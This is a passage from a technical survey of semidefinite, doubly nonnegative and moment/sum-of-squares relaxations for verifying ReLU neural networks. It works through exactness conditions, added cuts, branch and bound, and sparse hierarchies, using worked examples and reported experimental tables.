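If $\hat z$ is positive, the relaxation is exact if and only if $\rho\ge\hat z$ or

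$$\rho<\frac{\hat z}{1-\min(0,\hat x/\hat z)} .$$

For $\hat x=-1$ and $\hat z=1$, the relaxation is loose when $\tfrac12\le\rho<1$. The true distance is $2-\rho$ for these radii, while the relaxation gives $\sqrt{3(1-\rho^2)}$. At $\rho=0.75$ the two values are 1.25 and 1.15, and at $\rho=0.99$ they are 1.01 and 0.24. At $\rho=1$ the starting input already meets the target, so the true distance jumps to zero. The relaxation's value must fall to zero continuously, so it drops below the true distance before $\rho$ reaches 1.

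For a whole layer without biases, Zhang gives a sufficient condition. Let $\hat z_{\min}$ be the smallest entry of the target and $\kappa=\|W\|^2\,\|(WW^T)^{-1}\|_\infty$. The relaxation is exact if

$$\rho<\frac{\hat z_{\min}}{2(1+\kappa)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|W\hat x-\hat z\|_\infty<\frac{\hat z_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa}.$$

DeepSDP is also trivially exact when the starting input already meets the target. The theorem's condition requires every entry of the target to be positive and the radius to be small, so every neuron is active at the solution. A classification claim concerns a half-space, which is the limit of balls with growing radii and increasingly distant centres. The condition fails in that limit, so the theorem does not show that DeepSDP is exact for half-spaces.

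In Zhang's experiments, the relaxation was exact more often than the theorem guarantees. He ran 1,000 problems on the layers of a convolutional digit classifier, using one held-out image as the starting input and the output for another as the target. With one layer, he reports a rank-one solution every time. The theorem does not cover this layer because it has several times more neurons than pixels, so $WW^T$ is not invertible. With two or more layers, he reports no rank-one solutions.

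His explanation uses the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$, which computes the same function as one ReLU. With a single layer, the relaxation requires the hidden vector to lie in a ball around the target. With two layers, the first hidden vector only has to be a point from which the relaxed second neuron can reach that ball. These points form a nonconvex region bounded by a hyperboloid. The region contains vectors that lie off the axis but are barely longer than the true solution, and these can give a smaller distance than any real input achieves.

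### How the gap grows with depth

The same kind of network shows how quickly the gap can grow. Apply the ReLU $k$ times to an input in $[-4.5,0.5]$. The true maximum is 0.5 for every $k$, because every ReLU after the first leaves its input unchanged. Without bounds on the intermediate layers, the semidefinite bound rises:

| Layers | Semidefinite bound | True maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.781 | 0.5 |
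| 2 | 1.266 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.624 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.821 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.209 | 0.5 |

Each output vector of a relaxed neuron lies on the sphere that has the input vector as a diameter, so the neuron can turn its input through any angle $\theta$ up to 90 degrees while multiplying its length by $\cos\theta$. A single large turn therefore shortens the vector much more than many small turns adding up to the same angle.

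For three or more layers, the best input vector is $-2\vec e+2.5\vec v$, where $\vec v$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $\vec e$. The first neuron removes the negative part and outputs $2.5\vec v$, which has no component along $\vec e$ and so stands for an output of 0. The later neurons turn this vector towards $\vec e$ in equal steps, and the bound is

$$2.5\,\cos^k(90^\circ/k).$$

It approaches 2.5, the half-width of the input interval, as $k$ grows. In a real run, all the vectors are collinear with $\vec e$, so they have no perpendicular part to convert into output.

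Coupling the layers does not necessarily help. In the two-layer network, the optimal vectors already satisfy the pairwise slope constraint between the two neurons with equality, so adding it leaves the bound at 1.266. Adding the interval bounds $0\le y\le0.5$ for each neuron makes the bound exact at any depth. But in wide networks, interval bounds also loosen from layer to layer, so they do not always stop the growth.

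### Past the limit of single-neuron linear relaxations

The triangle relaxation gives exactly 0.5 for this chain at every depth, but it has limits on other networks. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) put the linear-programming verifiers of the time into one framework. They then solved that framework's best relaxation for ReLU networks exactly, in experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years. For several classifiers of digits and small photographs, this relaxation did not significantly narrow the gap between what attacks could break and what existing verifiers could prove. They concluded that this class of methods has an inherent barrier.

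A relaxation of this kind replaces each neuron's graph separately with a convex region, and for a ReLU the smallest such region is a triangle. Suppose 100 ReLU neurons each read a different input, the input vector has Euclidean length at most 1, and the network outputs the sum of the neuron outputs. The true maximum is 10, reached when every input is 0.1. Each pre-activation ranges from $-1$ to 1, so the triangle lets neuron $i$ output up to $\tfrac12(x_i+1)$. The sum of these limits is at most 55, which is the relaxation's bound. Even at the zero input, the triangles let every neuron output 0.5, for a total of 50.

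The semidefinite bound is exactly 10, by the result for perpendicular rows above. At the zero input, a neuron's relaxed output is at most half the length of its input vector, and the squares of all 100 lengths add up to at most 1. The neurons therefore cannot all have large outputs at once, a limit that separate triangles cannot express. The semidefinite bound is also tighter for the six-neuron network, where it is not exact but gives 2.121, compared with 3 from the triangles.

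*SDP-CROWN* uses this effect for inputs with bounded Euclidean norm. For a layer of $n$ neurons, it needs one extra parameter, while traditional semidefinite methods need $n^2$. Its bounds can be up to $\sqrt n$ times tighter than separate bounds for each neuron.

A verifier can also get past the barrier without coupling neurons. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes one neuron at a time, but describes each neuron's output jointly with all its inputs instead of only with their weighted sum. A fast verifier based on this description outperformed the strongest possible verifier restricted to triangles. Since the triangles give the tighter bound on the chain and the semidefinite program gives the tighter bound on the 100 neurons, it also makes sense to use both sets of constraints in one program. Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues do this in *Efficient Neural Network Verification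 via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* and prove that the combination is tighter than the earlier semidefinite methods they compare it with.

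## Added constraints that tighten the bound

Every inequality in the Shor relaxation has a multiplier in DeepSDP, so an added constraint that tightens one program also tightens the other.

The neuron $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on $[-4.5,0.5]$ makes a good test, because the basic program gives a bound of 0.781 and the true maximum is 0.5. That program contains $y\ge 0$ and the box inequality, but not the product of $y\ge 0$ with the upper limit $x\le u$. Adding $y(u-x)\ge 0$ makes the bound exact for every $u>0$:

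$$u-y=\frac1u\Bigl[(u-y)^2+y(u-x)+(xy-y^2)\Bigr].$$

The bracket contains a square, the new inequality and the ReLU equation. For $u=0.5$, the inequality and the equation both have weight 2. The interval's lower limit $l$ does not appear, so a very negative $l$ no longer loosens the bound. In the lifted program, the new condition is $G_{xy}\le 0.5\,y$. The old optimum violates it, with $G_{xy}=1.5625$ and $y=0.781$.

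On the ReLU curve $xy=y^2$, so this product is equivalent to the output bound $y(u-y)\ge 0$ that repaired the neuron on $[-5,1]$. Multiplying $y\ge x$ by $x\ge l$ gives another inequality, $(y-x)(x-l)\ge 0$. Write $a=-l$ and suppose $a>0$. The two products together then prove the sloping side of the triangle relaxation:

$$\begin{aligned}u(x+a)-(u+a)y={}&\frac ua\,(y-x)(x+a)+\frac au\,y(u-x)\\&+\frac ua\Bigl(x+a-\frac{u+a}{u}\,y\Bigr)^2-\frac{(u+a)^2}{ua}\,y(y-x).\end{aligned}$$

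A program with both products is therefore at least as tight as one with the triangle, and it can exclude points that the triangle allows. With only the triangle added, the program for the neuron on $[-4.5,0.5]$ still allows a lifted point with $x=-2$, $y=0$ and $G_{yy}=6.25$, although the square of an actual output never exceeds 0.25. The product $y(u-x)\ge 0$ excludes this point. In a deeper network, such an oversized entry would feed into the next layer and loosen the bound there.

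Some products of constraints do not tighten the bound. Ma and Sojoudi multiplied $y\ge z$ by itself and proved that the resulting inequality already follows from $G\succeq 0$, as expected for a square. They concluded that products of linear constraints only increase the computation time. This holds for the products they considered, which combine only the lower bounds $y\ge 0$ and $y\ge z$ of a single neuron, but it does not extend to products with upper bounds, as the example shows, or to products between different neurons.

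### What the pairwise constraints contribute

A pairwise slope constraint can make a loose bound exact. Take $y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$ on $[-1,1]$, and maximise the difference $t=y_1-y_2$. The true maximum is 0.5, but without the constraint the program returns 0.75. The pre-activations always differ by $\tfrac12$, so the slope constraint is $t(\tfrac12-t)\ge 0$, and

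$$\tfrac12-t=2\,t\bigl(\tfrac12-t\bigr)+2\bigl(\tfrac12-t\bigr)^2$$

proves the exact bound.

Fazlyab and colleagues compared DeepSDP with a linear program, an exact mixed-integer solver, and the 2018 semidefinite relaxation by Raghunathan and colleagues. For each depth, they generated 100 random ReLU networks with ten inputs, one output and Gaussian weights. Each input could take any value within 0.2 of 1. The table gives each method's average upper bound on the output, and the average running times of the two semidefinite programs.

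| Hidden layers | Exact | DeepSDP | 2018 relaxation | Linear program | DeepSDP time | 2018 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 | 0.8 s | 0.6 s |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 | 8.3 s | 4.7 s |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 | 34 s | 31 s |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 | 79 s | 95 s |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 | 165 s | 208 s |

DeepSDP's advantage comes from constraints that the 2018 relaxation lacks, not from duality. The pairwise constraints probably contribute most, which is consistent with the experiments. Coupling neurons within a layer made no difference in these experiments, and the two bounds differ by only 1% with one hidden layer. With five layers, where DeepSDP can couple neurons across layers, the 2018 bound is 22% higher.

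The table has no column for DeepSDP without pairs, so it does not isolate the effect of the pairwise constraints. Fazlyab and colleagues tested this effect separately on random networks with two inputs and ten neurons per layer, bounding the output set by a polytope with six facets. The pairwise constraints shrank the polytope, most clearly for deep networks, but the results were published only as plots, without numbers. They also found that most pairs did not tighten the bound, and had no method for picking the useful ones in advance. Leaving out all pairs within a layer is a reasonable default, but the example with $y_1$ and $y_2$ shows that this can loosen the bound when two neurons have nearly the same weights.

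The networks are random, so the results may not carry over to trained ones. The exact solver supplied values only for one and two layers. At two layers, DeepSDP's average is 24% above the exact average, and the linear program's is almost four times as high. The true outputs probably also grow with depth, so the table does not show how much of the increase from 2.52 to 218.8 is relaxation gap.

For the ReLU, a pairwise slope constraint limits only the sum $y_i(y_j-z_j)+y_j(y_i-z_i)$. Both terms are nonnegative in every run of a network, so a program could require each of them to be nonnegative separately. Brown and colleagues, who restated DeepSDP as a lifted program, listed the separate conditions as if they were equivalent to the sum. They are stronger. Take the three unit vectors of the six-neuron network and let

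$$g(x)=u_1\cdot x+|u_2\cdot x|+|u_3\cdot x|$$

on the unit disc, with each absolute value written as two ReLUs. The true maximum is 2, and DeepSDP with all its slope constraints gives $3/\sqrt2\approx 2.121$. At the lifted optimum, the two terms for the neurons with weights $u_2$ and $-u_3$ are $-\tfrac1{16}$ and $\tfrac3{16}$. Their sum is positive, as the slope constraint requires, but a separate condition would exclude this point. Since the optimum is unique, the bound would then fall. Bounds from the restated program may therefore be tighter than those of DeepSDP itself.

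### Linear cuts and products across the network

An inequality added to tighten a relaxation is often called a cut. Batten and colleagues add the sloping upper side of the triangle as a linear cut for each neuron. Brown and colleagues attribute this choice to the 2018 relaxation sometimes giving looser bounds than the triangles alone. On $[-4.5,0.5]$ the cut is $y\le (x+4.5)/10$, which gives the exact bound 0.5 because $x\le 0.5$.

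Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, also use products. They apply the reformulation-linearisation technique, which multiplies pairs of linear inequalities and replaces each product of variables with an entry of the lifted matrix. The main difficulty is the number of possible products. For example, 300 neurons with four linear inequalities each give 1,200 inequalities and 719,400 pairs. They therefore work layer by layer and add the products in stages. They report that the share of cases certified rose from 0% to 82% for networks of about 10,000 nodes, and from 35% to 70% for networks of about 1,000.

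These gains are large, and they apply to whole verification problems as well as to the values of bounds. But each extra constraint adds work for the solver, and experiments by Ueda and colleagues showed that redundant bounds can stop it from converging on deep networks.

### Nonconvex cuts

The constraints so far are all linear in $G$. Ma and Sojoudi instead approximate the nonconvex inequality that the relaxation drops, $\hat X-\hat x\hat x^T\preceq 0$, one direction at a time. For a chosen vector $\varphi$, let $t=\varphi^T\hat x$ and $s=\varphi^T\hat X\varphi$. The relaxation enforces $s\ge t^2$ but not $s\le t^2$. If $t$ lies between $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, however, every real run satisfies

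$$s\le(\xi_1+\xi_2)\,t-\xi_1\xi_2 ,$$

whose right-hand side is the straight line through two points of the parabola $s=t^2$. Dividing the range of $t$ into shorter parts gives a line for each part, and the lines follow the parabola more closely. A real run satisfies the inequality for the part in which its own $t$ lies.

The requirement that at least one of several inequalities holds is still not convex. An auxiliary linear program therefore looks for a single linear inequality that holds in every part and excludes the current lifted solution. If it finds one, Ma and Sojoudi add it, solve the semidefinite program again and repeat. They take $\varphi$ from the eigenvectors of the current difference between $\hat X$ and $\hat x\hat x^T$. (The algorithm they print uses $\hat x\hat x^T-\hat X$ and asks for its positive eigenvalues, but this matrix has none. The sign needs reversing.)

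Splitting the interval quickly tightens the bound for the neuron on $[-4.5,0.5]$ when $\varphi$ selects $x$. Cutting the interval in half at $-2$ lowers the best available bound from 0.781 to 0.521, the bound for the half $[-2,0.5]$. Cutting it into three equal parts gives exactly 0.5, because the last part, $[-1.167,0.5]$, satisfies the one-neuron condition $-l\le 3u$.

Ma and Sojoudi tested the method on classifiers for Iris, a small data set of flower measurements. The input radius was 0.15 for the networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers, and 0.075 for those with 15.

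| Hidden layers | Division points | Certified without cuts | Certified with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 80% |
| 15 | 5 | 0% | 60% |
| 15 | 20 | 0% | 100% |

All the percentages are multiples of 20, which would fit a test on five flowers, the number for which they plot bounds and list running times. For the 10-layer network, the method took between 143 and 166 seconds per flower, and more than half of that time went to the auxiliary linear programs. The cuts tightened the bound enough to prove the claims but did not make the relaxation exact. In the last row, the average difference between the trace of $\hat X$ and $\|\hat x\|^2$, which is zero for a real run of the network, fell from 514 to 70, so the lifted solutions were still far from rank one.

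In another method, Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio add a nonlinear constraint and handle it by solving a sequence of convex, layer-based programs. They prove that this method gives tighter results than earlier semidefinite methods.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can also tighten the bound with branch and bound. It picks an undecided neuron, bounds the output once with the neuron on and once with it off, and keeps the larger bound. If that bound is still too loose, it splits on another neuron. In *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio combine branch and bound with linear constraints based on eigenvectors and prove that the combined method can reduce the relaxation gap to zero.

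The first split of an input set may not tighten the bound. The six-neuron network $f(x)=|u_1\cdot x|+|u_2\cdot x|+|u_3\cdot x|$ has a true maximum of 2 and a semidefinite bound of 2.121. Splitting the disc at $u_1\cdot x=0$ leaves the bound at 2.121, because the output on the half where $u_1\cdot x\ge 0$ equals the function $g$ above, whose DeepSDP bound is also 2.121, and the other half is a mirror image.

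Splitting again on the sign of $u_2\cdot x$ makes the bound exact. If $u_1\cdot x$ and $u_2\cdot x$ are both nonnegative, the output is $-u_3\cdot x+|u_3\cdot x|$, because the three vectors add up to zero. The relaxation bounds each of the two terms by 1. If instead $u_2\cdot x\le 0$, the output is

$$(u_1-u_2)\cdot x+|u_3\cdot x| .$$

The vector $u_1-u_2$ has length $\sqrt3$ and is perpendicular to $u_3$, so the bound is the maximum of $\sqrt3\,p+q$ subject to $p^2+q^2\le 1$, which is 2. The remaining two cases follow by symmetry. Solving four semidefinite programs therefore gives the exact bound, while solving one does not. In the worst case the number of programs doubles with every undecided neuron, so exact verification can still be hard even with the guarantee of a zero gap.

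### An exact convex program

Brown and colleagues show that exact verification can be written as a single convex program without any splitting. They describe each neuron by $y$ and $y-z$, the positive and negative parts of $z$. Both are nonnegative, and the ReLU equation makes their product zero. They also describe each input by its positive and negative parts, and they give each input inequality a slack variable, a nonnegative number that measures how far the inequality is from being tight. The vector of all these numbers and the constant 1 therefore has no negative entry in any real run of the network.

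The program requires the lifted matrix to be completely positive, meaning it is a sum of matrices $ww^T$ where each vector $w$ has no negative entries. The other constraints are linear in the matrix. For every equation $V\lambda=v$ that defines the network or the input set, the program includes the equation and its square. It also sets the entry for $y(y-z)$ to zero for every neuron.

To see why this is exact, write the vectors in the sum as $w_k=(\lambda_k,\xi_k)$. The last diagonal entry of the matrix is 1, so $\sum_k\xi_k^2=1$. The equation and its square give $\sum_k\xi_kV\lambda_k=v$ and $\sum_k(V\lambda_k)^2=v^2$. Hence

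$$\sum_k\bigl(V\lambda_k-\xi_kv\bigr)^2=v^2-2v^2+v^2=0 ,$$

and every $\lambda_k$ satisfies $V\lambda_k=\xi_kv$. The entry for $y(y-z)$ is a sum of products of nonnegative numbers, so it can be zero only if each product is zero. After division by $\xi_k$, each $\lambda_k$ is therefore an actual run of the network on a permitted input. (Because the input set is bounded, a nonzero $w_k$ cannot have $\xi_k=0$.) The objective is an average of the outputs of these runs, with weights $\xi_k^2$, and an average cannot exceed the true maximum.

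The argument about the squared equations also works for an ordinary positive semidefinite matrix, but the ReLU argument does not, because without sign restrictions the products can cancel, as they did for the neuron on $[-5,1]$.

The program is convex but no easier to solve than the original problem. Even testing whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. Brown and colleagues have moved all the difficulty of verification into the complete positivity condition, so that is the condition that has to be approximated.

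### The doubly nonnegative relaxation

A doubly nonnegative matrix is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. Every completely positive matrix is doubly nonnegative, and the converse holds for matrices up to size 4 × 4. For larger matrices, being doubly nonnegative is a weaker condition than being completely positive, but a semidefinite program can enforce it.

Replacing complete positivity with this condition gives a relaxation that includes many of the earlier cuts. For example, the entry for $y$ times the slack $u-x$ must be nonnegative, and this is the product that fixed the neuron on $[-4.5,0.5]$. More generally, Brown and colleagues prove that once a program includes a slack variable for each linear inequality, along with the corresponding equation and its square, adding products of two of these inequalities cannot tighten it further. The matrix also contains the separate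 products behind the pairwise slope constraints, so the relaxation includes those constraints too.

They tested it on the same 100 small random networks. It was often exact, and its median gap was orders of magnitude smaller than those of DeepSDP, the method of Batten and colleagues, and the 2018 relaxation. They also removed one group of constraints at a time. Without requiring nonnegative entries, the relative error ranged from 243 to 51,000, and without the squared network equations, it ranged from 63 to 40,000. The older methods omit some or all of these constraints but had much smaller errors because they include bounds on individual neurons instead.

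The relaxation is not always exact. In the lifted solution of the six-neuron network, the product of any two positive or negative parts is $(1+w\cdot w')/8$, where $w$ and $w'$ are the corresponding unit vectors. This product is never negative, so constraining the entries to be nonnegative leaves the bound at 2.121. Closing the gap requires splitting the problem into cases, as above, or using products of more than two factors.

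The relaxation also needs a larger matrix. For the digit classifier with 784 pixels and 300 hidden neurons, splitting every input and neuron into two parts and adding slack variables gives about 3,700 rows, compared with 1,085 in DeepSDP. Each entry of the matrix also has its own inequality.

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, reduce the number of unknowns by writing the matrix as $YY^T$, where $Y$ has only two columns. This makes the problem nonconvex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum whose value is below the relaxation's true maximum. The value is a certified upper bound only once suitable multipliers prove that the optimum is global. The solver's multipliers may not prove this even when it is true, because many of the nonnegativity constraints hold with equality at the same time, so many sets of multipliers are possible. Zhang and colleagues search these sets for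 the one whose certificate matrix has the largest minimum eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is nonnegative, the bound is proved.

The two-column version found the global optimum of the relaxation in 95% of cases on networks like those of Brown and colleagues, and in 84% to 100% of cases across networks of other widths and depths. The relaxation was exact in all but two instances. The certificate never accepted a local optimum that was not global. In 0.075% of cases it failed to confirm a bound that matched the exact answer, because the solver ran out of time.

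The claim that the method scales needs qualification. Zhang and colleagues measured its speed on a toy network with all weights equal to 1, all biases equal to 0 and a single permitted input. The running time of the two-column version grew far more slowly than that of the interior-point solver, which ran out of memory at 11 layers of 11 neurons. But that time excludes the search for multipliers, which is a semidefinite program of the same size as the original. Until that search takes less computation, the fast step produces only a candidate bound. They did not test trained networks, and they leave open whether the relaxation remains nearly exact on large ones.

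## Moment and sum-of-squares hierarchies

The Shor relaxation uses products of at most two variables. None of the constraints of that kind in the previous section brought the bound for the six-neuron network below 2.121, although the true maximum is 2. The Lasserre hierarchy, which Jean-Bernard Lasserre introduced in 2001, adds products of higher degree. Each order gives a bound at least as tight as the one before, but its semidefinite program is much larger. *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022) explains that the unknowns are moments, which are averages of products of the variables under some probability distribution.

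### The relaxation of order k

Let $\mathbf{x}$ again be the vector of the input and all the neuron outputs, with $N$ entries. For random inputs from $X$, every polynomial $p(\mathbf{x})$ has an average $\mathbb{E}[p]$. These averages satisfy $\mathbb{E}[1]=1$ and $\mathbb{E}[p^2]\ge 0$. They also satisfy $\mathbb{E}[g\,p^2]\ge 0$ for each inequality $g\ge 0$, and $\mathbb{E}[h\,p]=0$ for each equation $h=0$, that describes the network or the input set. The relaxation treats the averages of all monomials up to degree $2k$ as unknowns and imposes only these conditions, so the values it allows may not be the averages of any distribution.

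Let $m_k$ be the vector of all monomials of degree at most $k$. The moment matrix of order $k$ contains the averages of all products of two such monomials, and each inequality $g\ge 0$ has a localising matrix:

$$M_k=\mathbb{E}[m_k m_k^T],\qquad M_{k-1}(g)=\mathbb{E}[g\,m_{k-1}m_{k-1}^T].$$

(The subscript $k-1$ is right because every constraint here has degree 1 or 2.) The relaxation of order $k$ maximises $\mathbb{E}[c^Tf]$ subject to the conditions that $\mathbb{E}[1]=1$, all these matrices are positive semidefinite, and $\mathbb{E}[h\,p]=0$ for every equation $h=0$ and every polynomial $p$ of degree at most $2k-2$.

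With one variable $x$, the constraint $1-x^2\ge 0$ and $\mu_i=\mathbb{E}[x^i]$, the two matrices of order 2 are

$$M_2=\begin{bmatrix}1&\mu_1&\mu_2\\ \mu_1&\mu_2&\mu_3\\ \mu_2&\mu_3&\mu_4\end{bmatrix},\qquad M_1(1-x^2)=\begin{bmatrix}1-\mu_2&\mu_1-\mu_3\\ \mu_1-\mu_3&\mu_2-\mu_4\end{bmatrix}.$$

The order-1 relaxation is the Shor relaxation. At this order, the vector $m_0$ contains only the constant 1, so each localising matrix is the single number $\mathbb{E}[g]$, and the condition is $\mathbb{E}[g]\ge 0$. The moment matrix $M_1$ contains the averages of all products of two variables, so it is the lifted matrix $G$ with the constant first instead of last.

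An identity given earlier proved that order 2 is exact for the neuron $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on $[-5,1]$. In terms of moments, the proof uses the conditions

$$\mathbb{E}[y(1-y)^2]\ge 0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[y^2(1-x)]\ge 0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[y^2(y-x)]=0 .$$

Together they give $\mathbb{E}[y]\ge\mathbb{E}[y^2]$, which rules out the Shor solution with $\mathbb{E}[y]=1.125$ and $\mathbb{E}[y^2]=2.25$.

### Polynomials as multipliers

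The dual of the order-$k$ relaxation minimises $d$ subject to an identity between polynomials,

$$d-c^Tf=\sigma_0+\sum_j\sigma_jg_j+\sum_i\tau_ih_i .$$

Here $\sigma_0$ and every $\sigma_j$ are sums of squares of polynomials, the $\tau_i$ are arbitrary polynomials, and each term has degree at most $2k$. On a permitted run of the network, the terms with $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_j$ are nonnegative and the terms with $\tau_i$ are zero, so $c^Tf\le d$. At order 1, the $\sigma_j$ are nonnegative numbers and the $\tau_i$ are numbers of either sign. These are the multipliers of DeepSDP. Higher orders let each multiplier depend on the input and the neuron outputs.

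Finding such an identity is still a semidefinite program. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals $m_k^TAm_k$ for some positive semidefinite matrix $A$, and matching coefficients gives linear equations in the unknowns.

For the six-neuron network, order 2 is enough to close the gap. Write its output as $t=a_1+a_2+a_3$, with $a_i\ge 0$ and $a_i^2=(u_i\cdot x)^2$. This rewriting leaves the order-1 bound unchanged. Now let $r=\|x\|^2$ and define

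$$D_{12}=(a_1-a_2)(a_1+a_2-3a_3),$$

with $D_{23}$ and $D_{31}$ obtained by rotating the indices. Apart from multiples of the three equations, which vanish on every run,

$$\begin{aligned}4-t^2={}&\tfrac29\bigl(D_{12}^2+D_{23}^2+D_{31}^2\bigr)+\tfrac12(1-r)^2\\&+(1-r)\Bigl(\tfrac72+(a_1-a_2)^2+(a_2-a_3)^2+(a_3-a_1)^2\Bigr).\end{aligned}$$

The last bracket is a sum of squares that multiplies the disc constraint $1-r\ge 0$. Unlike a constant multiplier, it grows when the three absolute values differ. Combining the identity with $2-t=\tfrac14(4-t^2)+\tfrac14(2-t)^2$ proves $t\le 2$, the exact maximum. Every term is zero, for example, at $x=u_1$, where $(a_1,a_2,a_3)=(1,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The proof requires a 21 × 21 moment matrix instead of a 6 × 6 one.

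### What Putinar's theorem promises

Putinar proved in 1993 that every polynomial that is strictly positive on the permitted set has a representation of this form, provided that the constraints satisfy a boundedness condition. This condition, usually called Archimedean, requires $R^2-\|\mathbf{x}\|^2$ to have such a representation for some number $R$. It is stronger than requiring the set to be bounded, because the bound must follow algebraically from the constraints. Chen, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization*, point out that the condition can always be met for a bounded set by adding a redundant constraint that $\mathbf{x}$ lies in a large enough ball.

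A ReLU network on a box does not need the extra constraint. The multipliers that made the DeepSDP matrix negative definite at any depth, with $c$ set to zero, write a multiple of $R^2-\|\mathbf{x}\|^2$ as a weighted sum of the constraints plus squares. A box given only by linear inequalities also works from order 2 on, because

$$(x-l)(u-x)=\frac{(x-l)^2(u-x)+(u-x)^2(x-l)}{u-l}.$$

For every $d$ above the network's true maximum, $d-c^Tf$ is strictly positive, so a certificate exists at some order. The bounds never increase as the order increases, and they therefore converge to the true maximum.

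The theorem does not specify the order needed. It also does not guarantee that any finite order reaches the maximum itself, because $d-c^Tf$ is zero at the worst input when $d$ equals the maximum. Chen and colleagues cite a result that the hierarchy is exact at a finite order for generic problems, meaning all except a negligible set of coefficients. This result may not cover networks, because the ReLU equation $y(y-z)=0$ has fixed coefficients. Convergence can also be slow, even on very simple problems (*Slow convergence of the moment-SOS hierarchy for an elementary polynomial optimization problem*, 2024). For any fixed order $k$, the program's size is polynomial in the size of the network, so by the hardness result of Froese and colleagues, no fixed order can stay within a constant factor of the maximum on every network unless P = NP.

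A solver can sometimes detect that its bound is exact. *Learning Polynomial Activation Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses a test called flat truncation, which compares the rank of a moment matrix with the rank of the smaller moment matrix inside it. If the ranks agree, the bound is exact and one can compute maximising points from the matrix. At order 1 this is the earlier rank-one condition, but at higher orders the rank may be larger. For $|x|$ on $[-1,1]$, written with $a^2=x^2$ and $a\ge 0$, the Shor solution averaged the two maximisers and gave the input 0, which is not a maximiser. An order-2 solution that mixes the two maximisers has rank 2, and one can recover both 1 and $-1$ from it.

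### The size of the higher orders

With $N$ variables, the moment matrix of order $k$ has side length $\binom{N+k}{k}$. A network with 10 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons has 310 variables, which gives the following sizes.

| Order | Side of the moment matrix | Unknown moments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311 | 48,515 |
| 2 | 48,516 | about 397 million |
| 3 | 5,061,836 | about 1.3 trillion |

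Storing the order-2 matrix alone takes about 19 gigabytes in double precision. For the digit classifier with 784 pixels and 300 neurons, the matrix would have 589,155 rows and as many columns. The full hierarchy is therefore practical only for very small networks, and every application to larger ones leaves out most of the products.

### Cliques that follow the layers

The constraints for one layer involve only that layer and the one before it. If two variables never share a constraint or a term of the objective, their joint moments may be unnecessary. Sparse versions of the hierarchy therefore group the variables into overlapping sets called cliques and build a separate moment matrix for each clique. Matrices whose cliques overlap must have the same moments for the shared variables. In the dual, the certificate is a sum of polynomials, each in the variables of one clique.

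Take a chain of three ReLUs, $y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)$ and $y_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)$, with $x$ in $[-9,1]$ and no bounds on the intermediate neurons. This is the earlier chain scaled by a factor of two. The true maximum is 1, and the Shor bound is about 3.25. The cliques are $\{x,y_1\}$, $\{y_1,y_2\}$ and $\{y_2,y_3\}$. At order 2, each has a 6 × 6 moment matrix, whereas the full relaxation has one of side 15. The certificate starts from

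$$1-y_3=\tfrac12(1-y_3)^2+\tfrac12\bigl[(1-y_1^2)+(y_1^2-y_2^2)+(y_2^2-y_3^2)\bigr],$$

and each of the three differences has a proof within one clique:

$$\begin{aligned}
1-y_1^2&=(1-y_1)^2+2\bigl[y_1(1-y_1)^2+y_1^2(1-x)-y_1^2(y_1-x)\bigr],\\
y_1^2-y_2^2&=(y_1-y_2)^2-2\,y_2(y_2-y_1),\\
y_2^2-y_3^2&=(y_2-y_3)^2-2\,y_3(y_3-y_2).
\end{aligned}$$

The sparse bound of order 2 is therefore exact, and each further ReLU in the chain adds one line of the same kind. The squares $y_1^2$ and $y_2^2$ carry the information from one clique to the next and cancel in the sum. Only the first clique needs terms of degree above two.

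*Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) works through a network of the same shape, but includes the output as a fifth variable, which adds a fourth clique. In a general fully connected network, each clique consists of two adjacent layers. Any two neurons in a layer share a clique because every neuron in the next layer takes both as inputs.

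A sparse hierarchy converges to the true maximum if the cliques can be ordered so that each clique's overlap with the earlier ones lies inside a single earlier clique. A network's layers satisfy this condition automatically. At order 1, splitting the matrix does not loosen the bound, by the completion theorem that Berrada and colleagues used. At a fixed higher order, the sparse bound can be looser than the full one because the sparse hierarchy omits products that link distant layers.

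The reduction in matrix size depends on the width of the layers. For the network with 310 variables, the cliques have 110, 200 and 200 variables, so the order-2 matrices still have sides of 6,216 and 20,301. The matrices are much smaller for a network with two inputs and eight layers of eight neurons, where the full matrix has side 2,278 and no clique's matrix is larger than 153 × 153.

Newton and Papachristodoulou leave out the pairwise slope constraints, because those between distant layers would merge the cliques.

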